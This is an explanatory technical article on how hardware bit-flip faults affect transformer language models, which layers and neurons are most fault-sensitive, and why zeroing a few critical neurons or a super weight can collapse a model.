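# Suppressing critical neurons in transformers: why setting them to zero can backfire, and what can be done instead

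## Neurons, hardware faults and the ways to set a neuron to zero

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's large language models. Running one takes billions of multiplications and additions on a graphics processor (GPU), and occasionally the hardware gets one wrong or a number changes in memory. Most such faults don't affect the output, but a few ruin it. One remedy that takes little computation is to set a number that looks wrong to zero. This is reasonable for most numbers in a network. But Qin, Yu and colleagues found in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) that removing a few particular neurons can collapse a whole model, and setting those neurons to zero is less obviously reasonable.

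### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, which share a layout but have different weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulates faults in models including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 blocks and represents each token with 3,072 numbers.

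Each block starts with attention. It multiplies the token vectors by three weight matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. The block compares queries with keys by dot products, a softmax function turns the results into positive shares that add up to one, and each token receives a mixture of the value vectors in those shares:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. A fourth matrix, the output projection, then transforms the mixture. Information passes between tokens only through attention, so that is also how a wrong number in one token reaches the others.

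The feed-forward half of the block works on each token separately. It widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function ACT and narrows the vector again. Ma, Amarnath and Chatterjee, in *Error Resilient Transformers*, write it as

FFN(X) = ACT(XW₁ + B₁) W₂ + B₂

The matrix W₂ is the down projection. In Phi-3.5-mini, the widening step produces 16,384 numbers from 3,072, and the down projection brings the result back to 3,072.

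Each half adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. This running sum, called the residual path, is the main data path through the model. The down projection's output stays in the sum for all later blocks unless one of them cancels it. Because the sum can grow, the model normalizes the vector at fixed points, for example by dividing all its entries by their root mean square. This keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it also makes each normalized entry depend on the size of all the others.

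### What counts as a neuron

The matrix products in a block all have the same form. For token i and output position j, a layer computes

yᵢⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ xᵢₖ wₖⱼ

where x is the input, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. The literature uses the word "neuron" for two different things in this formula. Ma and colleagues treat each single value yᵢⱼ as a neuron output, and their simulated faults hit such values one at a time. Qin and colleagues mean the whole position j of a layer, whichever token is passing through, so that masking a neuron changes its value for every token of every input. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, that comes to 1,000 values instead of one.

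Here, a neuron is a channel, meaning one position in a layer's output vector. The model recomputes the value at that position for every token. A neuron is critical if corrupting or removing it changes the model's output far more than doing the same to a typical neuron. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether zeroing is safe comes from confusing results about single values with results about channels.

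### Soft errors

A soft error is a temporary hardware fault that flips bits without damaging the chip. High-energy particles and fluctuations in temperature or voltage can cause soft errors. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, point out that smaller transistors and lower operating voltages have made GPUs more susceptible. They flipped bits in the instructions of running language models and sorted the outcomes. The fault may have no effect on the result, the program may crash or hang, or it may finish normally with a wrong output and no error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC).

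With one flipped bit per run, roughly 15 to 30 percent of runs went wrong, depending on the model. Illegal memory accesses accounted for more than 90 percent of the crashes, and no choice of replacement value would prevent those. Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent corruptions to their cause. Numerical errors, mostly values that had become far too large, caused 178 of them, and corrupted addresses caused the other 22. The choice of replacement value therefore matters for most silent failures, but not for every hardware fault.

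A silent hardware fault can still have obvious effects. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a language model operating software tools. Some of the damaged models repeated a single token until they hit the output limit, which any user would notice. Others kept writing fluent, well-formed commands that contained a wrong number or a wrong recipient. The harm was modest on average. On a set of smart-home tasks, exact-match accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent.

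It matters a good deal where the fault lands. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026), which concerns error-correcting codes for neural networks, puts the two main cases in one line. If a layer with weights H should compute y = Hx, a faulty layer computes

y = (H + E)x + e

The term e is a neuron output error, which is one value computed wrongly for one token. The term E is a weight error, which is a fault in a stored parameter. An error of size E in wₖⱼ adds xᵢₖE to neuron j for every token i until someone reloads the weight, so the size of the neuron's error varies with the input.

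Weight faults did more harm than computation faults when the output was long. When Huang and colleagues injected a single fault while the model was reading the prompt of a programming task, average accuracy over three models fell from 42.43 percent to 40.18 percent for computation faults and to 38.23 percent for weight faults. The two kinds of fault did comparable harm on multiple-choice questions, where the first generated token decides the answer.

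An error-correcting code (ECC) often protects memory by storing extra check bits next to the data. As *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) explains, the common kind can correct one flipped bit but only detect two, so after a double flip the system can flag a weight as wrong but cannot recover its original value. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of fault-tolerant language models, assumes that ECC is sufficient and examines only computation errors. That assumption seems a bit generous, since Huang and colleagues note that not all GPUs or on-chip memories have full ECC, and Rubey and colleagues chose two-bit faults specifically because single-error correction cannot repair them.

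Attackers can also flip bits deliberately, for instance with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring ones. A model's average resilience to soft errors is poor evidence of its resilience to such attacks, because random faults usually hit bits that hardly matter, while an attacker can choose which bits to flip.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 16-bit floating-point number (float16) consists of one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary numbers its value is

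±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

with e the exponent bits read as a whole number and f the fraction bits read the same way. Take 0.5, which is 2⁻¹. Its exponent field holds 14, in binary 01110, and its fraction field holds 0. Flip the top exponent bit and the field becomes 11110, which is 30, so the number is now 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flip the lowest fraction bit instead and 0.5 becomes about 0.5005. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5.

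The direction of the flip also matters. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536, unless the number is between 1 and 2, in which case it becomes infinity or an invalid value. Flipping the bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number. For example, 4 becomes about 0.00006, which is effectively zero. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* found that, in image classifiers, 0-to-1 flips in the high exponent bits were more likely to cause silent corruption than 1-to-0 flips.

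Measurements on transformers match the arithmetic. Phi-3.5-mini normally answers a set of yes-or-no reading questions with 84 percent accuracy. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit (bit 14, counting from 0), accuracy fell to 62.79 percent, but it stayed at or above 80.46 percent when they flipped any other bit. For a transformer that generates video, *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) reports an average performance drop of 46.3 percent from flipping the same bit and at most 3.4 percent from flipping any other. During training, only exponent flips had a measurable effect on the small model in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

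Formats with more exponent bits fare worse. In bfloat16, which is also 16 bits long but has eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Huang and colleagues ranked bfloat16 as the least able to recover from errors among the formats they compared. Chai and colleagues traced an example in 32-bit arithmetic, where one flip changed 0.2 into a huge number that spread through later calculations and led to a wrong output with no error reported. They give that number as 3.4 × 10³⁸, but the bit pattern they print works out to 6.8 × 10³⁷, a difference that does not affect the outcome.

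Normalization partly explains why one such number can do so much damage. Suppose a token's vector has 3,072 entries of about size 1, and one of them becomes 32,768. The root mean square of the vector rises from 1 to about 590. Normalization divides every entry by this value, so the other entries shrink to almost nothing and the next layer receives a vector dominated by the faulty entry.

### Rates and scores

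Fault studies often report how many faults they injected as a bit error rate (BER), but they define it differently. In *ReaLM*, the BER sets the rate of random bit flips. Ma and colleagues use the probability that a given neuron output is wrong. The same BER can therefore describe quite different conditions. If each bit of a 16-bit value flips with probability 0.001, about 1.6 percent of values contain an error, compared with 0.1 percent if the probability applies to whole values. Huang and colleagues and Rubey and colleagues avoid the problem by injecting one fault per run, but this shows more about the harm of a single fault than about how a model performs on unreliable hardware.

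To score a language model without giving it a task, researchers use perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and Qin and colleagues measured 10.88 for an undamaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Wikipedia text. Blind guessing from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size in Llama 3.2, would score 128,256. Anything above that means the model gives the correct token less probability, on (geometric) average, than guessing would.

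Recovery is the share of the fault-caused loss that a protection wins back:

recovery = (protected − faulty) / (fault-free − faulty) × 100%

If a fault lowers accuracy from 80 to 30 percent and a protection brings it back to 70, the protection has restored 40 of the 50 lost points, so recovery is 80 percent. Huang and colleagues call this quantity fault coverage when they test checksums. For the same final accuracy, recovery is higher when the fault is more severe. A protected model that ends up half a point below normal has recovered 99 percent of a 50-point loss, but only half of a one-point loss, so recovery should be read alongside the final accuracy.

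### Three operations that all go by "zeroing"

Ablation replaces the correct value of yᵢⱼ with zero for a chosen neuron j, for every token and every input. Researchers ablate neurons to find out what the model loses without them, as Qin and colleagues did. An engineer who disabled a fault-sensitive neuron as a precaution would be making the same change to the network.

Dropping a flagged value is a much smaller intervention than ablating the neuron. When a check flags one value yᵢⱼ as probably wrong, the system sets that value to zero and leaves the neuron unchanged for all other tokens. The range-guided drop of Ma and colleagues does this to values outside the range recorded in fault-free runs. Under a persistent weight error, the check may flag the same neuron for token after token, and dropping then has nearly the same effect as ablation.

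Weight masking sets a stored weight, wₖⱼ, to zero when a memory check detects that it is damaged beyond correction. The sum that gives neuron j its value then loses one term, xᵢₖwₖⱼ, for every token. Because the sum has thousands of terms, the loss is usually slight, unless that term made up most of the total. The check need not take up extra memory. *SANAI* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights against deliberate bit flips, lists several schemes that store the check bits inside the weights themselves, including one from 2017 called weight nulling.

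The effect of setting a neuron to zero depends heavily on whether its value was already wrong. Ablating a healthy neuron can only remove information, whereas zeroing a faulty value replaces one error with another, equal in size to the healthy value. For the 0.5 that became 32,768, this reduces the error from more than 32,000 to 0.5. But some neurons normally hold values in the hundreds or thousands, and later layers rely on those values. Setting such a neuron to zero is a serious error, possibly worse than the fault. Designers of these protections therefore have to decide what should replace an untrustworthy value in a neuron the model depends on.

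## How the most fault-sensitive neurons are found

The most direct protection against wrong results is to do every computation twice and compare. This doubles the arithmetic, and a mismatch doesn't show which result is wrong, so finding the right one takes a third run. Shi, Ma and Li, who propose a fault-tolerant chip design called OrCA, say that protecting every element, as conventional designs do, adds too much overhead for large language models. When they injected faults into several models, faults in only 1 to 2 percent of the elements significantly affected the output. Duplicating the computation for 2 percent of the elements would add about 2 percent to the arithmetic, plus the overhead of treating those elements separately.

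The search also takes a lot of computation. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) note that testing every fault location in a language model could take billions or even trillions of runs. They sampled locations at random instead, and still needed more than 13 million injected faults and about 4,800 GPU hours. But an engineer does the search only once per model, while protection adds overhead to every run.

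### Injecting faults one layer at a time

The standard method is to damage one layer, measure how much worse the model performs, restore the layer, and repeat with the next. Ma and colleagues did this in 2023 for a translation model and a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that treats patches of a picture as tokens. In 2026 Ma, Amarnath and colleagues extended the work to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and DistilBERT, a small text classifier.

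For neuron output errors, they flip random bits in the outputs of one layer, with new faults for every input, and run the whole test set. For weight errors, they flip bits in the layer's weight matrix before the run and leave them there for the whole test set. Because the result depends on which weights the flips hit, they repeat this with 100 random sets of flips and take the average. The score is the share of normal performance that the model loses:

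relative error = (fault-free − faulty) / fault-free × 100%

The Vision Transformer has 12 blocks with six weight matrices each, giving 72 scores. Because the blocks behaved similarly, Ma and colleagues averaged the scores across them to get one for each of the six matrix roles. This makes the results easier to use but hides differences between blocks at different depths. In DistilBERT, faults in the first six layers reduced performance by 21.15 percent on average, compared with 5.47 percent for the last six.

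The table below shows the 2026 results for the two larger models, in percent of normal accuracy lost. Error rates differ between columns, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Faulty layer | Vision Transformer, output errors (rate 3 × 10⁻⁴) | GPT-2, output errors (rate 3 × 10⁻⁵) | Vision Transformer, weight errors (rate 10⁻⁷) | GPT-2, weight errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0 | 0 | minimal | about 2 |
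| Key | 12–14 | 1 | minimal | about 2 |
| Value | 61 | 74 | 24.0 | 29.9 |
| Attention output projection | 12–14 | 17 | 26.2 | 35.0 |
| Feed-forward, widening | 4 | 15 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| Feed-forward, down projection | 12–14 | 15 | 73.2 | 89.3 |

Under output errors, the value layers are by far the worst. The 2023 study found the same at a higher rate: at one wrong value per thousand, faults in the value layers cost the Vision Transformer 89.4 percent of its accuracy. The attention formula explains most of this. Attention gives token i the mixture

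zᵢ = Σₖ aᵢₖ vₖ

where the aᵢₖ are the softmax shares. An error of size E in one entry of vₖ adds aᵢₖE to the same entry of every token that attends to token k, and nothing limits how large E can be. A fault in a query or a key can only change the shares. As long as the scores stay finite, the shares remain positive and add up to one, so each entry of zᵢ stays between the smallest and the largest healthy value in that position. The token may receive the wrong mixture, but it's still a mixture of correct numbers.

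This also suggests why faulty keys did more damage than faulty queries in the Vision Transformer. A wrong query affects the mixture for one token, whereas a wrong key affects the mixture for every token that attends to it. Faulty keys hardly affected GPT-2, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its architecture. The error rate was also ten times lower for GPT-2, which may explain part of the difference.

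When the errors are in the weights, the order changes and the feed-forward layers are the most sensitive. Ma and colleagues attribute this to size, because the feed-forward matrices are four times as large as the attention matrices and so collect four times as many flips at the same error rate. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each flip either ruins the model or does nothing, and flips in GPT-2's attention output projection ruin it 35 percent of the time. Four times as many flips should then ruin it 1 − 0.65⁴ = 82 percent of the time, and the measured losses for the feed-forward layers are 83.9 and 89.3 percent. So a single feed-forward weight is probably not much more dangerous than a single weight in the output projection, and protecting the feed-forward matrices by duplication would mean copying four times as many weights. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since the query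 and key matrices are as large as the value matrix and are almost immune.

### Flipping only the top exponent bit

Most random bit flips have no measurable effect, so most of the work in a random injection study goes into harmless faults. Ma and colleagues therefore flipped only what they call the most significant bit. They must mean the top exponent bit, because they choose it for its effect on a number's magnitude, whereas the most significant bit is strictly the sign bit. On DistilBERT, random flips at a rate of 10⁻³ per output value and top-bit flips at 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave nearly the same vulnerability for each layer.

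The models use 32-bit numbers, so about one in 32 random flips hits the top exponent bit. A random flip rate of 10⁻³ therefore flips top exponent bits at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and both experiments had about the same number of these flips. The random experiment also had 31 times as many flips in other bits. Those extra flips made little difference, which is good evidence that the top exponent bit causes nearly all the damage. The shortcut of flipping only this bit should help most in studies that inject one fault per run, where it avoids about 31 of every 32 runs.

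Chai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They flipped chosen bits in the registers that GPU instructions use, 500 times per position. Flips in the top exponent bit caused silent corruption in 23.4 percent of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2 percent for Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1 percent for flips in the low-order bits. Crashes were spread much more evenly over the bits, so the shortcut does not help predict them.

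Top-bit injection also misses the flips that make large values much larger, which matters for critical neurons. In a number of magnitude 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number. For example, 200 in float16 has the exponent field 10110. Flipping the top bit gives about 0.003, whereas flipping the next bit gives 51,200. For neurons that normally hold large values, top-bit injection therefore measures the effect of losing the value.

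The shortcut doesn't work for integer formats, which have no exponent. Sun and colleagues found that versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights kept nearly all their performance under two-bit weight faults.

### Injection studies on language models

The models in the table above are small by current standards, and none of them generates long answers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups injected faults into models with up to 32 billion parameters and measured the effect on the final answer.

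Sun and colleagues injected one fault per run into a random position of a random linear layer inside the transformer blocks. For computation faults, they flipped one or two bits of an output value. For weight faults, they flipped two bits of a weight, because they assumed error-correcting memory would repair a single flip. Performance fell by 2.28 percent on average. Weight faults caused the largest drop, 13.09 percent, in Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems.

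The study also found that weight faults spread further than computation faults. If the rows of a layer's output are tokens and the columns are neurons, a damaged weight corrupts a whole column. The next layer mixes the columns, so every value for every token is then wrong. A computation fault that makes one output value wrong corrupts only one row of the next layer's output, and the normalization that follows often suppresses the error. On the mathematics problems, weight faults produced repetitive or meaningless text in 13.28 percent of outputs, compared with about 1 percent for computation faults. Model size had no clear effect between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

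Some language models contain parts that Ma and colleagues didn't test at all. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks per block and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When Sun and colleagues damaged router weights, the choice of experts changed in 78.6 percent of runs, although the translation score fell by only 2.1 percent. Chai and colleagues compared the parts of a model by asking how often an error in a part's output leads to a wrong final output:

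vulnerability = runs with a wrong final output / runs in which the part's output was wrong

The most vulnerable part of every model was the final matrix, which turns the last token vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Its vulnerability exceeded 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and feed-forward layers scored roughly 0.03 to 0.06, and normalization scored below 0.02. The final matrix's high score is unsurprising because no later layer can dampen its errors, but a search confined to the transformer blocks would miss it.

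The studies disagree about which blocks are most sensitive to faults. Chai and colleagues found the first block of Llama-3.2-3B far more vulnerable than the rest, with an error rate near 0.3. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was worst after faults in the last three or four blocks. On science questions, a fault in any of the first 29 blocks of Phi-3.5-mini left accuracy between 81.26 and 82.21 percent, while a fault in one of the last three left it between 80.16 and 80.39 percent. These differences are small, and the experiment probably makes the early blocks look less sensitive than they are, because Huang and colleagues injected the fault while the model was producing its first answer token. At that point the model processes a single token and reads the keys and values of all the earlier ones from memory, where they are still correct. Later blocks can therefore dilute an early error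 with correct information. A fault that occurs while the model is processing the prompt has more ways to spread.

Within the last block, Huang and colleagues found that the down projection was the most sensitive part in all three of their models. A fault there lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions by 7 to 10 points. Their explanation is that a layer that widens the vector spreads an error over more numbers, while a layer that narrows it concentrates the error. The Vision Transformer fits this explanation, with losses of 4 percent for the widening layer and 12 to 14 percent for the down projection, but GPT-2 lost 15 percent for both. The explanation also can't account for the value layers, which keep the dimension the same but were the most sensitive in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. Huang and colleagues rated the value projection as only moderately sensitive, but they scored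 it together with the queries and keys, which may have hidden its sensitivity.

### Ranking neurons by their response to noise

Injection works well for six kinds of layer, but not for hundreds of millions of neurons. Qin and colleagues rank individual neurons without injecting hardware faults. They take a text of 30 tokens, turn it into its input vectors x, and add random noise to them 100 times. For each neuron s they record the average change in its value:

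Imp(s) = (1/K) Σₖ |aₛ(x) − aₛ(x + αεₖ)|

Here aₛ is the neuron's value, εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, α = 5 sets the strength of the noise, and K = 100 is the number of samples. The first stage takes about a hundred runs on a short text, however many neurons the model has.

A high score only makes a neuron a candidate, so in the second stage Qin and colleagues set the top-scoring neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity has risen at least tenfold. They call this a greedy search, though the order of the list is fixed. The list seems stable. For a given model, they found the same neurons with any text longer than ten tokens, in five languages, and after fine-tuning.

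The second stage has to remove neurons together, because testing them one by one would miss them. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons by this definition, and its perplexity starts at 17.9. Removing any one of the four raises it to at most 18.5, and removing any three raises it to at most 24.9. The model collapses only when all four are removed. Qin and colleagues tested these smaller combinations in two models with four critical neurons each. Their list for Qwen2.5-32B has 45 neurons, some of which may contribute nothing to the collapse, because every neuron ranked above the one that finally triggers it is included.

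A bigger concern is that the score uses absolute changes. A neuron that normally holds 1,000 and changes by 1 percent scores 10, while a neuron that doubles from 1 to 2 scores 1. The ranking therefore favours neurons with large values, whether or not they are unusually responsive. Qin and colleagues tried to show that their neurons don't stand out merely because of their large values by repeating the experiment in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, with almost identical results. This shows that rounding doesn't cause the collapse, but it doesn't test whether the neurons hold unusually large values.

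### Gradients, relevance scores and outliers

A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error changes when a neuron's value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every neuron. If L is the error and a the neuron's value, then setting the neuron to zero changes the error by roughly

ΔL ≈ −a · ∂L/∂a

Ranking neurons by the size of ∂L/∂a alone leaves out the factor a, so it underrates neurons with large values and small gradients. Even the full product, a · ∂L/∂a, is reliable only for small changes, and both zeroing a value of 1,000 and turning 0.5 into 32,768 are large changes. When Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons from models with about 70 billion parameters, in order of gradient, perplexity rose a little and then levelled off.

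Relevance scores also work backwards from the output, dividing it among the neurons of the last layer according to how much each contributed, then dividing each share among the neurons one layer down, and so on. Some hardware designs use these scores to choose which neurons to compute three times. Like gradients, they describe the fault-free network, so they are evidence of what the model uses but only indirect evidence of what a fault would do.

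Picking outliers takes even less computation. An engineer runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the values, and marks those far outside the usual range. Shi and colleagues identify their critical 1 to 2 percent of elements as such outliers. They report that OrCA, which protects these elements selectively, outperforms conventional designs of equal or larger chip area at fault rates up to ten times higher.

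Qin and colleagues also compared their method with a ranking by activation size. Removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen by that ranking again raised perplexity only modestly. This doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues, because the two teams define "critical" differently. Shi and colleagues count elements whose corruption noticeably changes the output, while Qin and colleagues look for the neurons whose joint removal destroys the model, typically a few per hundred million. The elements Shi and colleagues count make up a share of the whole about a million times larger.

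### Why a weight error on an outlier channel is amplified

Outliers in the input to a layer are dangerous for another reason. Each output value yᵢⱼ is a sum of terms xᵢₖwₖⱼ plus a bias, so a fault that changes the weight wₖⱼ by E alters only one term, and the output is off by

Δyᵢⱼ = xᵢₖ E

The output error is the input value times the weight error. If channel k normally holds values around 0.5, the layer halves the weight error, but if it holds values around 300, the layer multiplies the error by 300 for every token where the channel is that large. When the fault hits the output value directly, the error doesn't depend on the input.

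Flipping the top exponent bit of a float16 weight of 0.02 changes it to about 1,311. If the weight's input comes from an ordinary channel with a value of 0.5, the neuron's value is then off by about 655. If it comes from an outlier channel with a value of 300, the error is about 393,000, which is more than float16 can represent. Smaller changes to the weight also matter when the input is large. Flipping the highest fraction bit changes the same weight by only 0.0078, which causes a negligible error of 0.004 for the ordinary channel but an error of 2.3 for the outlier channel.

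For a weight error of a given size, the total error in the layer's output over a text is proportional to Σᵢ |xᵢₖ|, the summed magnitude of the input channel that the weight reads. An engineer can therefore rank weights with little computation by recording this sum in fault-free runs, then protect those that read from the largest channels first. The ranking reflects only the error in the layer's own output, and later layers determine how much of that error reaches the end of the network.

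### Rankings that need not agree

A neuron's sensitivity to input noise, its importance to the output and its sensitivity to hardware faults are different quantities. Sensitivity to input noise measures how strongly the layers before the neuron pass on a change in the input. The other two depend on the layers after the neuron, but the size of the change differs. Importance is the effect of removing the neuron's healthy value, so the change is as large as that value. When a hardware fault flips a bit, the size of the change depends on the number format and on which bit flips.

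An example with three hypothetical neurons shows how much the rankings can differ. Each neuron holds a float16 value and contributes that value, multiplied by a weight, to a single output.

| Neuron | Healthy value | Weight | Change under input noise | Output change if set to zero | Output change if top exponent bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0008 | 52 |
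| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 16,384 |

Neuron B ranks first by noise score, A by removal, and C by fault injection. Disabling A would do the most harm, but zeroing C does almost none compared with leaving the fault in place.

In real networks, the rankings overlap to some extent. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) compares two of the quantities directly. One experiment flipped bits in the weights of one layer at a time, and a second replaced whole layers with a function that passes its input through unchanged. The two curves had a similar shape, with the first layer and layers 8 and 9 of 12 among the most sensitive. But the faults were in 8-bit integer weights, where no flip can produce an enormous number. Such a fault is more like losing part of a layer, so one would expect its effect to track importance. The agreement may well be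 weaker in floating-point models.

The two sets of results also overlap on the down projection. Huang and colleagues found it to be the most fault-sensitive part of the last block, and Qin and colleagues found most of the neurons whose removal collapses a model there. But the results agree only on the type of layer, and each such layer has thousands of neurons. Qin and colleagues tested their ranking by setting neurons to zero, not by flipping bits, so it is better evidence of which neurons a model can't do without than of where a random fault would do the most damage. An engineer deciding where to put fault detection should rank neurons by the damage that injected faults cause. Whether it is then safe to zero a flagged neuron depends on how important that neuron is to the model.

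## What happens when a healthy critical neuron is set to zero

A language model can usually do without a random selection of its neurons. When Qin and colleagues set 1,000 randomly chosen healthy attention neurons in Llama-3.2-3B to zero, perplexity rose from 13.5 to 14.1 on average. Zeroing just four healthy neurons from the top of the team's noise ranking raised it to about 387,000.

### Results for 21 models

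Qin and colleagues tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models came from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen families, plus models that DeepSeek made by further training Llama and Qwen models. They masked all the critical neurons they had found in each model, then measured perplexity on larger collections of text. In six models, this meant masking only three neurons, and in 18 it meant masking 13 or fewer. The table shows eight of the results on Wikipedia text. Results on ordinary web pages were similar.

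| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

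Gemma-7B scores far worse than blind guessing, but Qwen2.5-32B still predicts text much better than chance with 45 neurons masked. When Qin and colleagues set the threshold at a hundredfold rise in perplexity instead of a tenfold one, masking 1,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B didn't reach it.

The severity of the damage seems to depend more on model family than on size. Eight of the 21 models ended with a perplexity below 10,000, and all eight are Qwen models or DeepSeek models built on Qwen. The paper's abstract is a little misleading because it mentions a 72-billion-parameter model and a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude in the same sentence. That rise occurred in Gemma-7B. Perplexity in the 72-billion-parameter model rose about 2,200-fold, or just over three orders of magnitude.

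Further training doesn't remove the weakness. Masking the same seven neurons raised perplexity to 33 million in Llama-3-70B, 21 million in Llama-3.1-70B and 3.9 million in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Most of the critical neurons are in down projections, but masking neurons in other layers can also damage the model. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the layers that widen the vector raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity from 13.5 to 498. Qin and colleagues call the effect of masking these layers mild, although 498 is 37 times the normal value and well past their own tenfold criterion for collapse. Down projections differ mainly in that masking only a handful of their neurons causes collapse.

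### Test scores of zero

Qin and colleagues also gave three of the largest models seven standard tests, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Before masking, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 44.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 28.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After masking, all three models scored zero on all seven tests.

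GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The masked models scored zero, so they must have failed to give usable answers.

The MMLU-Pro test counted a response only if it contained the exact sentence "The answer is (X)", with a letter for X, so a model could have given the right answer in another form and still scored zero. The zeros on the more lenient tests are stronger evidence of damage. The grader for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, did not check whether the answer was right, and passed any response with at least two of six kinds of signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols or the word "therefore". The programming test accepted anything that looked like code, without running it. The masked models failed these tests too, and their sample outputs show why. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered every sample question with a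 row of slashes, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced a jumble of Chinese characters, brackets and digits.

### The threshold

Perplexity barely changes as the first few critical neurons are set to zero, then jumps. Qin and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has three critical neurons, and the question "What is the capital of France?" With the first neuron set to zero, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With the first two at zero, the probability is 0.46, and "Paris" is still the most likely token. With all three at zero, "Paris" drops to rank 30,698 and its probability falls to 0.000005, which is lower than the 0.000008 it would have if every token in the vocabulary of about 128,000 were equally likely.

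Probabilities can make a gradual change look sudden, because softmax squeezes them between zero and one. Odds avoid this problem, and the drop is still sudden when measured in odds. Masking the second neuron lowered the odds of "Paris" from 2.8 to 0.84, a factor of about 3, while masking the third lowered them by a factor of about 170,000.

Tests of every combination in two small Llama models support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.2-3B, any one of the four critical neurons was enough to keep the model working, since masking the other three left perplexity at 30.2 or lower. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit, in which each neuron's function depends critically on the others but the remaining ones can partly compensate for a loss. The results fit compensation better than dependence. If each neuron depended on the others, removing one should disable them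 all, but the four behave more like backups for one another.

A further experiment multiplied the critical neurons by a constant factor instead of removing them. The numbers below are perplexities.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
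| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving the values does little harm, but cutting them to 30 percent ruins both models. This suggests that the neurons jointly supply a signal that has to stay above some minimum strength, and that it does so as long as enough of them remain.

Of the factors in the table, zero raises perplexity the most, more than reversing every sign. Fault protection that zeroes these neurons can therefore do more harm than the fault itself. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a fault that flipped the signs of all seven neurons for every token would raise perplexity to about 26, but zeroing them in response would raise it to nearly four million.

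### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can ruin a model, even though this removes only part of a neuron. They call such a weight a super weight. In Llama-7B, an early model from Meta, the super weight is in the down projection of an early block. Zeroing it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. Zeroing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights instead left perplexity at 6.08 and accuracy at 69.2 percent.

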